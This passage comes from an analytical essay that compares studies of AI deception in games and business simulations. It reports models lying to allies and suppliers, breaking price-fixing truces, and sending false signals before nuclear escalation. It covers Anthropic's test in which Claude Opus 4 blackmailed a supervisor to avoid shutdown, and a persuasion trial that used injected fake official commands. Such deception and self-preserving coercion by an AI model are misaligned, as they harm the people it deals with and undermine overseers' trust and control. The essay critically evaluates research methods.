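| Third revision | "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards" | 24.1% |

With the last version of the prompt, 66 per cent of Mistral-Small's orders were moves. The same prompt raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from three games in ten to nine in ten. The samples are small, but if the prompts were equally good, a difference that large would arise only about 2 per cent of the time.

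GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, showed a similar change, according to Every. The aggressive prompt turned it "from a patsy into a formidable contender". Claude Sonnet 4 was already strong without special prompting, so the ranking of models depends partly on the prompt.

Duffy and colleagues don't report how the prompts affected broken promises, which would have been the most useful result for judging deception. The prompts could have led to more broken promises or fewer. A model told to support its own attacks first will probably let down more allies, but a model that holds less often may carry out more of the joint attacks it has agreed to. A sharp rise in the betrayal rate after adding a few forceful lines would have been good evidence that the prompt contributed heavily to the June betrayals.

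### The persuasion trials

In the experiment where Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, Duffy and colleagues told it which method of persuasion to use and ran 20 trials of each method. DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini took turns as Turkey, and Mistral-Small played the other powers. Turkey succeeded with a power if that power stopped labelling it an enemy.

Lies succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and apologies also did much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, which achieved almost nothing. The researchers called these apologies sincere, but a model that apologises because it was prompted to may be deceiving too. In another condition, Turkey could insert text disguised as an official command, which succeeded 31 per cent of the time. R1 and Gemini were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1 mini had little effect without the fake command.

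These trials show that some models can lie to Mistral-Small with modest success when told to. Success meant a better label, and the trials ended after one phase of negotiation, so they don't show whether the lies would have won Turkey any territory.

### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

To reduce cost and variance, Duffy and colleagues evaluated only France, stopped the games at 1925 and allowed just three rounds of negotiation. They say these choices may limit how far their results generalise. The opponents were mostly Devstral-Small and Mistral-Small, which may not represent the full range of play, and Mistral-Small was the only target in the persuasion trials.

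Cost also limits who can repeat the work. Benchmarking one model cost between $15 (Mistral-Small) and $250 (o3). Duffy and colleagues suggest that later studies use all seven powers, longer games and more varied opponents. They also proposed adding human players in the preprint.

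## The same models in other tests of deception

Duffy and colleagues did not measure a betrayal rate for o3 or any Claude model, so we can't tell from their study whether those models deserved their reputations from June. Other researchers have tested several of the June entrants, or related models, in different settings. The results differ most sharply from June's for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models Every described as preferring peace. In a simulated nuclear crisis, it often acted more aggressively than it had announced, and it won more games than either of its rivals.

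### Claude Sonnet 4 in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then publicly signalled what it would do and privately chose an action, which could be different. Both the signal and the action came from a list of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

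Some scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The table excludes games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins–losses without a deadline | Wins–losses with a deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) correctly called Claude the most successful model, with a 67 per cent win rate. But a player no better than its opponents would win at least eight of 12 games about 19 per cent of the time. The difference between Claude's results with and without deadlines is a little harder to attribute to chance. If deadlines made no difference to Claude, a split as uneven as six wins out of six and two out of six would arise about 6 per cent of the time. Payne points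 out that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

Payne also compared Claude's signals with its actions.

| Level of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Less aggressive than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (under 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200–500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High (over 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

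He concludes that Claude deliberately built trust while little was at stake and exploited it once the crisis became nuclear. Its rivals rated its recent signals "highly credible" 51 per cent of the time and not credible 8 per cent.

The best evidence of intent is in Claude's private reasoning. Payne's essay about the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), describes a turn in which Claude signalled conventional action and then launched a nuclear escalation. Claude wrote that its rival probably expected more restraint, and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". It therefore believed its rival was mistaken, sent a signal that supported the mistake, and attacked because of it.

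This is strong evidence that Sonnet 4 can deceive, and it contradicts, at least for this model, the claim in Every's newsletter that the Claude models "couldn't abandon their collaborative instincts". These games also show little sign of a general preference for peace. Claude never chose all-out nuclear war, but it took actions at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike in 86 per cent of its games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

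### What the gaps between signals and actions can show

The figures for how often Claude deceived are weaker evidence than the example. Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points of each other, and presumably used the same rule for the table above. Most of the conventional options are only ten points apart, so a state that announces limited sanctions (20 points) and then orders artillery fire and air strikes (60 points) counts as matching its signal. Neighbouring nuclear options are mostly 75 to 150 points apart, so going one step beyond a signal usually counts as a mismatch. The spacing of the scale may therefore explain some of Claude's apparent honesty at low stakes and some of its dishonesty at high stakes.

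Sorting the turns by action also exaggerates the pattern. If a player tossed one coin to choose between a low and a high signal, and another to choose between a low and a high action, half of its high actions would be more aggressive than their signals and none would be less aggressive, even though the player had no plan. Claude was not choosing at random, since 84 per cent of its low actions matched their signals. But a rival needs to know how often Claude did what it had announced, and measuring that requires sorting the turns by signal.

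Random accidents also added to the gaps, but they were too rare to explain most of them. When a model chose a nuclear option, the software raised it by one to three steps in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, without telling the other side that this was an accident.

It is also unclear whether a false signal could mislead a rival before the rival committed to an action. Payne describes signals in one part of his appendix as a way for the two sides to communicate within a turn, but in another he writes that neither side sees the other's signal until both have committed to their actions. If the second description is right, a rival would see the false signal alongside the action that contradicted it. Claude could still deceive its rival through its earlier behaviour. The quoted reasoning fits this, because Claude expected its "previous responses" to mislead its rival.

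Claude's wins don't show that deceit helps a model win, either. The rules reward whichever side escalates further, whether or not it was honest about its plans. Without deadlines, GPT-5.2's actions averaged 78 points and Claude's 187, and GPT-5.2 lost every game against another model. With deadlines, GPT-5.2's average rose to 200, about the same as Claude's, and it won six games out of eight. Willingness to escalate explains these results at least as well as skill at deception does. Similarly, o3's wins in June could have come from better planning rather than deception.

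Payne says the models attempted deception "spontaneously", and he told Axios he was surprised at how easily they "grasped the potential of deception". Nobody told them to lie, but the software required a public signal and a separate private action every turn, which makes deception an obvious possibility, much as the diary prompt does in Diplomacy. The models also received descriptions of the two leaders. One leader was "cunning" and "unpredictable", and Claude once justified a move by its own "cunning and pragmatic nature". Each model played both leaders, so the descriptions can't easily explain why the models differed, though they may help explain why all three deceived.

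### Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

An earlier study seems to contradict the reputation of OpenAI's models. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets five points and the other gets nothing.

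In six of the tournaments, an OpenAI model and a Google model competed against ten simple programs, such as Tit for Tat, which copies its opponent's last move. Successful players had more copies in the next phase, and unsuccessful ones died out. The models made almost 32,000 decisions in all, but Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each version of the tournament only once.

The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round, which changes what a sensible player should do. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the player defects, and then defects for the rest of the match. If the match ends after each round with probability *p*, it lasts 1/*p* rounds on average. A player who always cooperates gets three points a round, or 3/*p* on average. A player who always defects gets five points in the first round and one in each later round, or 5 + (1 − *p*)/*p* on average. Cooperating therefore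 earns more points on average when *p* is below one half.

The table gives these expected scores (ignoring a cap of 30 rounds) and the rates at which two of the models cooperated against all their opponents.

| Chance of ending after each round | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
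| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros call Gemini "ruthless" and OpenAI's models highly cooperative, "a trait that proved catastrophic in hostile environments". In the 75 per cent tournament, Gemini grew from two copies to 16 while GPT-4o mini was eliminated. But Gemini cooperated in most rounds when cooperation was advantageous and almost never when it was not. Its prompt told it to maximise its score, so this looks like competent play rather than a preference for betrayal.

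Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, played only in the last tournament, where matches had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. It was the most forgiving of the three models. It cooperated again 63 per cent of the time after an opponent exploited it, compared with 47 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 9 per cent for Gemini.

These results provide little evidence about deception, because the players could not send messages, so defecting did not involve lying or breaking a promise. The models are also smaller or older than the ones that made the June games famous. Of the models in these tournaments, only Gemini 2.5 Flash also played in June. GPT-4o mini comes from the same company as o3, but it does not reason at length before it answers, and nothing in these tournaments suggests that o3 would play the same way.

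Payne nevertheless sees "striking parallels" between the models' personalities in the prisoner's dilemma and in the nuclear crisis. The parallels do not hold when time is short. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o mini kept cooperating when matches were likely to end soon, whereas in the nuclear crisis GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive as a deadline approached. Gemini 2.5 Flash adapted to the length of the match, but Gemini 3 Flash was about as aggressive with a deadline as without one.

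Payne also describes Claude in the earlier study as a "flexible and sophisticated strategist". The abstract he wrote with Alloui-Cros calls Claude "the most forgiving reciprocator", which fits the data better. Claude played in only one tournament, with a fixed probability of ending, so the study could not show whether it adapts.

The two studies therefore don't support the idea that each company's models have a lasting character. Even a single model can behave quite differently in two games. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the prisoner's dilemma ruthlessly, but in Diplomacy it broke the smallest share of its promises among the four models that Duffy and colleagues measured.

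### Claude Opus 4 and the threat of shutdown

The June claim that Claude refused to betray anyone was about Opus 4. Anthropic, its developer, had already tested how the model behaves when threatened with shutdown. According to Anthropic, Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor in a simulated workplace to prevent the shutdown, threatening to tell his wife and superiors about his affair. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of Anthropic's account.

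Anthropic then tested models from other companies, and those from every major provider showed "at least some willingness" to engage in harmful acts such as blackmail and corporate espionage. Anthropic attributes this behavior to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. At the time, it knew of no such cases outside tests.

The blackmail is evidence that Opus 4 isn't harmless, but it doesn't show that the model is dishonest. A blackmailer threatens to reveal something true, and the threat works only if the victim believes it. R1's threat to burn a fleet in the Black Sea also depended on being believed. A model could keep every promise it makes in Diplomacy and still threaten someone to protect itself.

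The tests also created unusual pressure. The model in Anthropic's test had learned that it was about to be shut down, whereas a Diplomacy player risks only losing a game. Summerfield and colleagues object to inferring a model's natural tendencies from its response to a situation built to provoke that response, and their objection applies here. The phrase "at least some willingness" could also describe a model that resorts to blackmail once in a hundred runs or nearly every time. The episode shows that Opus 4 will harm someone under some conditions, but not how often it does so or how it compares with o3.

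### LieCraft and the choice to deceive

In most of these tests, researchers have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it chose to deceive. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the model makes that choice explicitly. Five players go on a series of missions. Before each one, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator, who helps the mission, or a defector, who sabotages it while pretending to help. The players then play cards, discuss what happened and can accuse someone of being a defector.

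This design separates a model's willingness to deceive from its skill at deception, because it shows both whether a model chooses to become a defector and how quickly a defector is caught. Olson and colleagues tested 12 models, including four that had played in June: o4-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They left out o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because of the cost, so the study does not cover the models with the strongest reputations.

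They report that all 12 models were willing to act unethically, conceal their intentions and lie outright. This is consistent with the May game, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attacked Austria after reassuring it. The finding also contradicts any claim that Claude models as a group won't lie in a game. But because it applies to every model, it isn't evidence that Claude and OpenAI's models differ.

The scoring also limits what a choice to defect shows about a model. Olson and colleagues considered only rewards that gave a lone defector an expected advantage of between three and ten points over a cooperator, so that players had a reason to risk defecting. A model may therefore defect simply because that role scores higher. Choosing to cooperate is more informative because it means giving up points.

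Olson and colleagues also set the game in ten stories. In one, the players are adventurers on a quest, while in others they allocate hospital care or review insurance claims. The rules stay the same, so a change in a model's behaviour between stories would show the effect of the story.

Olson and colleagues built these versions because they doubt that results from ordinary games apply elsewhere. Game designers speak of a "magic circle" inside which normal social rules are suspended. Olson and colleagues argue that models recognise when they are in such a circle, and that models playing Diplomacy are acting the part of a country rather than showing a general tendency to deceive.

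This is plausible, but the evidence they cite for it is thin. Part of it concerns Cicero, which does no ordinary work that could be compared with its games. Their own hospital version is still a game, with cards, points and rules that permit sabotage.

### Do the results conflict?

One way to read these studies is that a model's disposition depends so much on the situation that no game can reveal a general one. The best support comes from models that changed their behaviour when conditions changed within the same test, because differences between tests can't explain those changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation fell from 85 per cent of rounds to 2 per cent when matches became shorter. GPT-5.2 went from restraint to nuclear escalation when it faced a deadline.

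In *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Shi (2026) studied language models in three kinds of setting and reached a similar conclusion. When the models played a game once and had to announce their moves, most broken promises came without any sign in their reasoning that they knew they were deceiving anyone. In repeated games, they planned most of their false promises. In a looser simulation about gathering resources, they planned to deceive by keeping quiet, which a count of lies would miss.

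The other reading is that the studies measure different things, so their results don't conflict.

| Test | What the model can do | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 Diplomacy games | make promises and break them | conduct towards allies and rivals |
| Payne | announce one action and take another | gaps between signals and actions |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | cooperate or defect without messages | cooperation |
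| Anthropic's workplace test | harm people to protect itself or its goals | willingness to do harm |
| Olson and colleagues | choose a role that requires deceit | willingness to deceive, and skill at it |

This explains some of the apparent contradictions. GPT-4o mini's cooperation is not evidence of whether o3 lies, and Opus 4 could be honest with its allies and still blackmail someone. The explanation fits Sonnet 4 less well. A false signal in the nuclear crisis is quite similar to a false promise in Diplomacy, and a model with a strong aversion to misleading its rivals should have avoided both.

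There may be no contradiction for Sonnet 4, though, because the best-known stories about Claude in June were about Opus 4. Every described the whole Claude family as peaceful, but the evidence for this was never strong for Sonnet 4.

Games can reveal something general about how models differ. In all seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments, the OpenAI model cooperated more than the Gemini model, though the gap varied from about two percentage points to 94. A difference between two models can thus persist even when the behaviour of one of them changes a great deal. There is good evidence for this within one kind of game, but comparing studies with different models, incentives and definitions can't show whether it also happens between a game and ordinary work.

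### How to test whether deception transfers

A proper test would give the same version of each model the same choice inside and outside a game. In an office version of the Austria and Turkey example, a model negotiates for one sales team and promises to help another team win a new client. If the other team believes the promise, it will move its staff to the new client and leave an old client unattended, and the model's team could then take that old client. The model would gain as much by lying as it did on the board, with the same chance of being found out.

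The test would need at least three versions, because an office differs from the game in its setting and in lacking explicit permission to lie. The first would be the board game, with rules that permit lying. The second would use the office story but still say that lying is allowed, and the third would use the office story without mentioning lying. If a model lied less only in the third version, permission would matter more than the setting. If it stopped lying in the second, where sales teams replace armies, the language of war would explain most of its behaviour in Diplomacy.

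Researchers would also have to measure deception the same way each time, by comparing the model's promise, its private notes and its action. They could order each model to lie in both settings to test how well it can, because a model that lies badly about sales may seem honest there when it is only incompetent.

Parts of such a test already exist. *LH-DECEPTION* describes a simulation in which one model carries out a long series of tasks while another supervises it and gives feedback. Apollo Research and OpenAI's September 2025 tests of covert actions could provide non-game tasks for o3. Neither would be enough alone, because hiding something from a supervisor is a different situation from misleading a rival. The game used for comparison would need a supervisor too.

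Testing whether deception in the game predicts deception at work would also take more than two models. If researchers compared only o3 and Claude, the more deceptive one in the game would also be the more deceptive one at work half the time by chance. With 12 models, the correlation between their rates of lying in the two settings would have to be about 0.58 before the usual test could distinguish it from zero. Each rate would need many independent runs, since noisy rates make a real correlation look weaker.

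Even then, the office would be simulated, and a model might recognise it as a test and behave better than it would in real work. Researchers could look in the model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test, though it may do so without writing it down.

The result could also be mixed. Suppose o3 lied in 60 per cent of the games and 6 per cent of the office tasks, while Claude lied in 20 per cent and 2 per cent. The games would correctly predict that o3 lies three times as often as Claude in the office tasks, but would overstate both models' rates there tenfold. They would help a company choose between the two models, but would mislead anyone who wanted to know how often either lies at work.

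## Later games with newer models

If the reputations from June 2025 describe lasting traits of model families, newer Claude models should keep their word even when doing so hurts their position, and newer OpenAI models should win by lying. By November 2026, newer models had played several other games that reward bargaining and betrayal. The results mostly go against both predictions, but the games differ so much from Diplomacy that the models may have changed less than the results suggest.

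### An unchecked claim about Diplomacy

New games of Diplomacy itself would be the most relevant evidence. In September 2026 an aggregator relayed a social-media post about supposed results from such games. According to the post, Claude models lied and betrayed other players more than any other model family, while GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, played best without needing to.

That would reverse both reputations, but the claim deserves little weight until someone publishes the games. No game records are known to support it, and its author, number of games and definition of a lie are also unknown. The definition could change the result, because a simple count of broken promises would include those a model broke by accident through muddled orders.

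### Price agreements between vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests language models by having them run businesses, provides better evidence. In its simulation Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500, runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and is scored on the money it has at the end. The model finds suppliers, sets prices and answers complaints by email. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

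In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 played six Arena games. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the models were told the other operators were AI models, but not which ones. They could complain to the management, which accepted their complaints but never acted on them.

Sol proposed the first price agreement, under which nobody would sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. Each bottle cost the operators $1.50. If customers always buy the cheapest bottle and all three operators charge $2.15, each operator earns 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales. An operator that charges $2.14 while the others keep to the agreement earns 64 cents on all of them, so the promise makes the betrayal profitable, as in the Austrian example.

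As soon as the others had agreed on a price, Sol undercut them by one cent, charging $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus also charged $2.14. Sol then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement that Sol had broken first. A misunderstanding wouldn't explain a cut of exactly one cent, so this is good evidence that an OpenAI model can deceive its rivals.

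Over the six games, though, Opus broke 11 truces, against two for Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. If all three models had been equally likely to break each of those 14 truces, the chance that one of them would break 11 or more would be about 0.2 per cent. The evidence is weaker than that, because a single price war can end several truces at once.

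The reports also don't give the number of truces each model made. If Opus agreed to 30 and broke 11, while Sol agreed to four and broke two, Sol would have been the less reliable partner. Breaking a price agreement is also an odd kind of betrayal, since price-fixing is illegal in the United States and customers gain when it collapses. Opus recognised at one point that an agreement might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements. According to Inc. Russia, Opus agreed to minimum prices while already planning to undercut them on the most profitable items, so at least some of its promises were lies.

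These games are better evidence than the June games in some ways. All six had the same three models, and there are counts for each model as well as anecdotes. But six games is still a small sample. The instructions also push the model toward deception by telling it to do whatever it takes to make money.

### Lies to suppliers

*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports September tests of three newer models. Each model ran the business alone six times, and the three then played four Arena games. None colluded. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games.

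If the two Claude models were equally inclined to collude, a split as complete as six out of six and none out of four would occur by chance about once in 210 times. The opponents had also changed, and may have been less willing to form a cartel. But Opus 5.5's repeated refusals suggest that it would have stayed out even with a willing partner.

All three models lied to their suppliers. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 worked out that it had been paying about 1.2 times a benchmark price for its stock, and decided to aim for 0.95 times the benchmark. It then sent a new supplier a list of prices that it said were roughly what its previous distributor had charged. Every price on the list was between 0.78 and 0.80 times the real one. This matches the ratio of its target price to the price it had been paying (0.95 / 1.2 is about 0.79), so the false prices were almost certainly deliberate.

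In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for and failed to get. The competing supplier matched the false price, which saved Opus money.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text available to it) when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. This is clearly better than the betrayal rate, which also includes mistakes. But a model can overlook a figure in its context window, so the test can still count some mistakes as lies. The test also works better for prices than for promises. When Sol agreed to charge at least $2.15, there was no true figure to compare with its words.

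The table combines several of Andon Labs' reports, including Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and press accounts of the July games.

| Model | Lies to suppliers | Price agreements with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none found | joined cartels, but less than earlier Claude models |
| Claude Opus 5 | invented competing quotes | in cartels in all six games; broke 11 truces |
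| Claude Opus 5.5 | invented competing quotes and past prices | none in four games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none seen | proposed a cartel; broke two truces |
| GPT-6 Sol | invented a competing quote | none in four games |

Neither company's models behave consistently. The Claude models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Fable 5, which came between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, a step back toward the earlier, more deceptive models. GPT-6 Sol is the first GPT model that Andon Labs has seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

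Models didn't need to lie to make money in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard with an average of $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 both lied, and they averaged $14,428 and $9,235 respectively. Astra is also said to have played Diplomacy best without deceit, but that claim is unchecked. The vending results make it a little more believable, but they can't replace the missing games.

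According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs has acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that Vending-Bench provides observations rather than a sound basis for ranking models by reliability. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson still thinks the results matter. He argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models do.

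### So Long Sucker and the length of the game

So Long Sucker is a board game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Four players each have chips of one colour and add them to piles. A player whose chip matches the one beneath it captures the pile. A player with no chips is out unless someone else helps, and the last player left wins. As in Diplomacy, players need allies although only one can win.

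Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B played 162 games of So Long Sucker in January 2026. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS won 67 per cent of the games with three chips per player but 10 per cent of the longer games with seven, while Gemini's win rate rose from 9 to 90 per cent. It attributes this reversal to Gemini's manipulation, which it says "compounds over time".

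The fuller results in Apart Research's *Deception Scales* do not support that explanation. The models played each length of game both in silence and with messages, but the headline result compares short silent games with long ones with messages. The game counts come from *SLS-Bench v1*, an exploratory ranking based on the same data. They seem to apply to each version of the game separately, because they add up to the correct total that way.

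| Version | Games | Gemini's wins | GPT-OSS's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 chips, silent | 43 | 9% | 67% |
| 3 chips, with messages | 43 | 35% | 33% |
| 7 chips, silent | 10 | 70% | 20% |
| 7 chips, with messages | 10 | 90% | 10% |

Gemini's share of wins rose from 9 to 70 per cent as games got longer, even though nobody could send a message, so the rise was not due to what it said to its opponents. Gemini may plan further ahead. Similarly, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 in no-press Diplomacy did not depend on messages.

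Messages made a difference in the short games. Gemini won four of 43 without them and 15 of 43 with them, a gap that chance would produce less than 1 per cent of the time. The messages may have helped through lies, honest bargaining or both. In the long games, the difference between seven wins in ten and nine wins in ten is too small to distinguish from chance.

The best evidence of deception is again a contrast between private and public text. Gemini wrote privately that Yellow was weak and that it should join Blue to eliminate Yellow, then betray Blue. It then told Yellow that they could both win by working together. Only one player can win, so Gemini was promising something it knew to be impossible. It also persuaded other players to put chips in an "alliance bank" for safekeeping, and later declared the bank closed.

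The counts of deception are much less convincing. The 237 "gaslighting phrases" that the article attributes to Gemini are uses of four expressions: "Look at the board" (89 times), "Obviously" (67), "As promised" (45) and "You're hallucinating" (36). An honest player correcting an opponent's mistake would use the first two, which make up about two thirds of the total. Apart Research also lists 107 contradictions between private thoughts and public messages. It attributes nine of them to GPT-OSS, although the same report states that GPT-OSS never recorded a private thought.

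In 16 further games, Gemini played against three copies of itself. The players never mentioned an alliance bank, but they referred 377 times to a "rotation" in which they would take turns fairly. The article concludes that Gemini cooperates when it expects the same in return and exploits opponents it recognises as weak.

That could be right, but four copies of one model may agree on a rotation just because they tend to propose the same plan. The article also cites the even win rate of about 25 per cent each, but this isn't evidence of cooperation, because four identical players will each win about a quarter of their games however they treat one another.

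It is also hard to tell how surprising it is that these 16 games had no mentions of an alliance bank. The other games had 23, but the chance of seeing none depends on how many games those came from. If each came from a different one of the 73 games with messages, the chance of seeing none in 16 games would be about 0.2 per cent. If all 23 came from five games, the chance would be about a third.

A follow-up, also titled *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, describes 605 games in which one person played against three models. The people won 88 per cent of them, and Gemini's share of wins fell to 3.7 per cent. The article says that AI deception works on other models but not on people. But its data suggest that the people often won simply because the models fought each other, whether or not the people saw through any lies. When models captured a pile, they eliminated another model 86 per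 cent of the time and the human 14 per cent. A random choice among the three opponents would have eliminated the human a third of the time.

The So Long Sucker experiments improve on the June games by reporting win rates for every model and comparing silent games with talking ones. But the most striking results come from ten games of each kind, and *SLS-Bench v1* describes its rankings as "not rigorous" because the models did not all face the same opponents. A planned second version will test each model against the same three. The games also provide little evidence about the two reputations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had played only 14 pilot games when the ranking came out, and GPT-OSS, the only OpenAI model, did worst in the games with the most room for deceit.

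### Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower is a party game similar to Mafia, in which a few players secretly belong to an evil team. The evil players know one another, while the good players must work out who they are. Every night the Demon, who leads the evil team, kills someone, and every day all the players vote on whom to execute. The good team wins by executing the Demon.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent about $20,000 on having language models play the game. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports on 386 games in which copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an Elo rating about 430 points above that of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out seven months earlier. Under the Elo formula, a player with that lead should win about 92 per cent of games against Opus 4.6.

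In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who learns who might be evil. One of its own teammates, whose power would work even after death, suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good players executed the teammate, and a player with the power to check confirmed that he had been evil. Because the accusation was true, the good players trusted the Demon for the rest of the game, and the evil team won. A program that counts false statements would count the Demon's lie about its role but not the true accusation that led the good players to believe that lie.

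Opus 5.5 showed similar skill when it played evil against Opus 4.6. The good players had correctly identified the Demon, but another evil player would secretly become the Demon if he died. She joined the call to execute him and argued that if the game continued after his death, the player claiming to be the Saint must have been lying and should be executed next. The Saint was telling the truth and agreed to the plan, even though the good team loses immediately if the Saint is executed.

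At least one Claude model can now plan an elaborate deception, whatever was true of Claude models in June 2025. But the game is almost no evidence of what Opus 5.5 prefers to do, because the rules put it on a team that has to lie. In the vending games, where it could choose whether to join in price-fixing, the same model refused about thirty times.

Astra's rating also reflects more than skill at lying. A model earns points on the good team too, by reasoning about evidence and catching liars, so a poor liar that reasons very well could still rank highly. Separate win rates for the two teams would show how much each skill contributed.

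Patel's games avoid several problems of the June series. There are far more games, a model's team determines whether it must deceive, and the rating system accounts for opponents. But each team consists of copies of one model, and Gemini's games against itself suggest that copies may coordinate unusually well. A model that plans smoothly with three copies of itself may work less well with other partners. As with Every's highlights, the games people discuss were chosen because they were memorable, so they may not be typical.

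### Why the later results differ

The claim about OpenAI was weak from the start because it generalized from one model's reputation to all of the company's models. Every's list included four OpenAI models, and only o3 became known for winning by deceit. The June accounts gave no reason to expect the same of GPT-4o, let alone of a model released a year later. Astra came first in Vending-Bench without lying, but that does not contradict what Every reported about o3.

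The June impression that Claude models kept their word more reliably than others may have been mostly noise. It came from a small number of games and some selected stories, and the May game already counted against it. If Claude models were never more reliable, Opus 5's broken truces were not a reversal.

Differences between the games could also explain a good deal. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the June entrants, sent false signals in Payne's nuclear crisis, so a Claude model did not need new training to look deceptive. Lying to a supplier is also less risky than lying to an ally in Diplomacy, because a wholesaler cannot see what a rival wholesaler charged, whereas Turkey finds out within a turn that Austria has taken Bulgaria. A model could be honest with its neighbours only because they would catch it lying, and lie whenever nobody can check. This explanation fits Opus 5.5 fairly well but fits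 Opus 5 badly, because Opus 5 broke truces with rivals that could see its prices and respond the next day.

How honest a model appears also depends on what is measured. Opus 5.5 looks scrupulous in its price agreements but dishonest in its emails to suppliers. According to the news aggregator TechFeed, Anthropic had reported five days before Andon Labs published its July results that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, because the same model may deceive at very different rates in an audit across many ordinary situations and in a year of running a business for profit.

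New training is still probably part of the explanation. The best evidence comes from the solo runs of Vending-Bench, where no rival models can affect the result. Only GPT-6 Sol lied in these runs, although Astra comes from the same company and generation. Andon Labs suggests that models misbehave if their training rewards it and then find ways to justify this to themselves. That is plausible, but Andon Labs can see only how the finished models behave and has just a few runs of each.

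Andon Labs found deception in Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but not in Opus 4.8. This may be a trait of the Claude family, which would contradict its reputation for honesty. However, the pattern comes from one simulation under one set of instructions, and a new model can quickly end a clean record, as GPT-6 Sol did.

Researchers could test these explanations by running Opus 4, o3, Opus 5.5 and Astra as the same country in the public Diplomacy harness, with the same prompt and opponents, and counting deliberate false promises the way Andon Labs counts false prices. If Opus 4 kept its promises and Opus 5.5 did not, training would be the likely cause. If both kept them, the vending machine setting probably brought out dishonesty that Diplomacy does not. If Opus 4 lied as often as o3, Claude's reputation from June would have been the result of chance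 in a few games.
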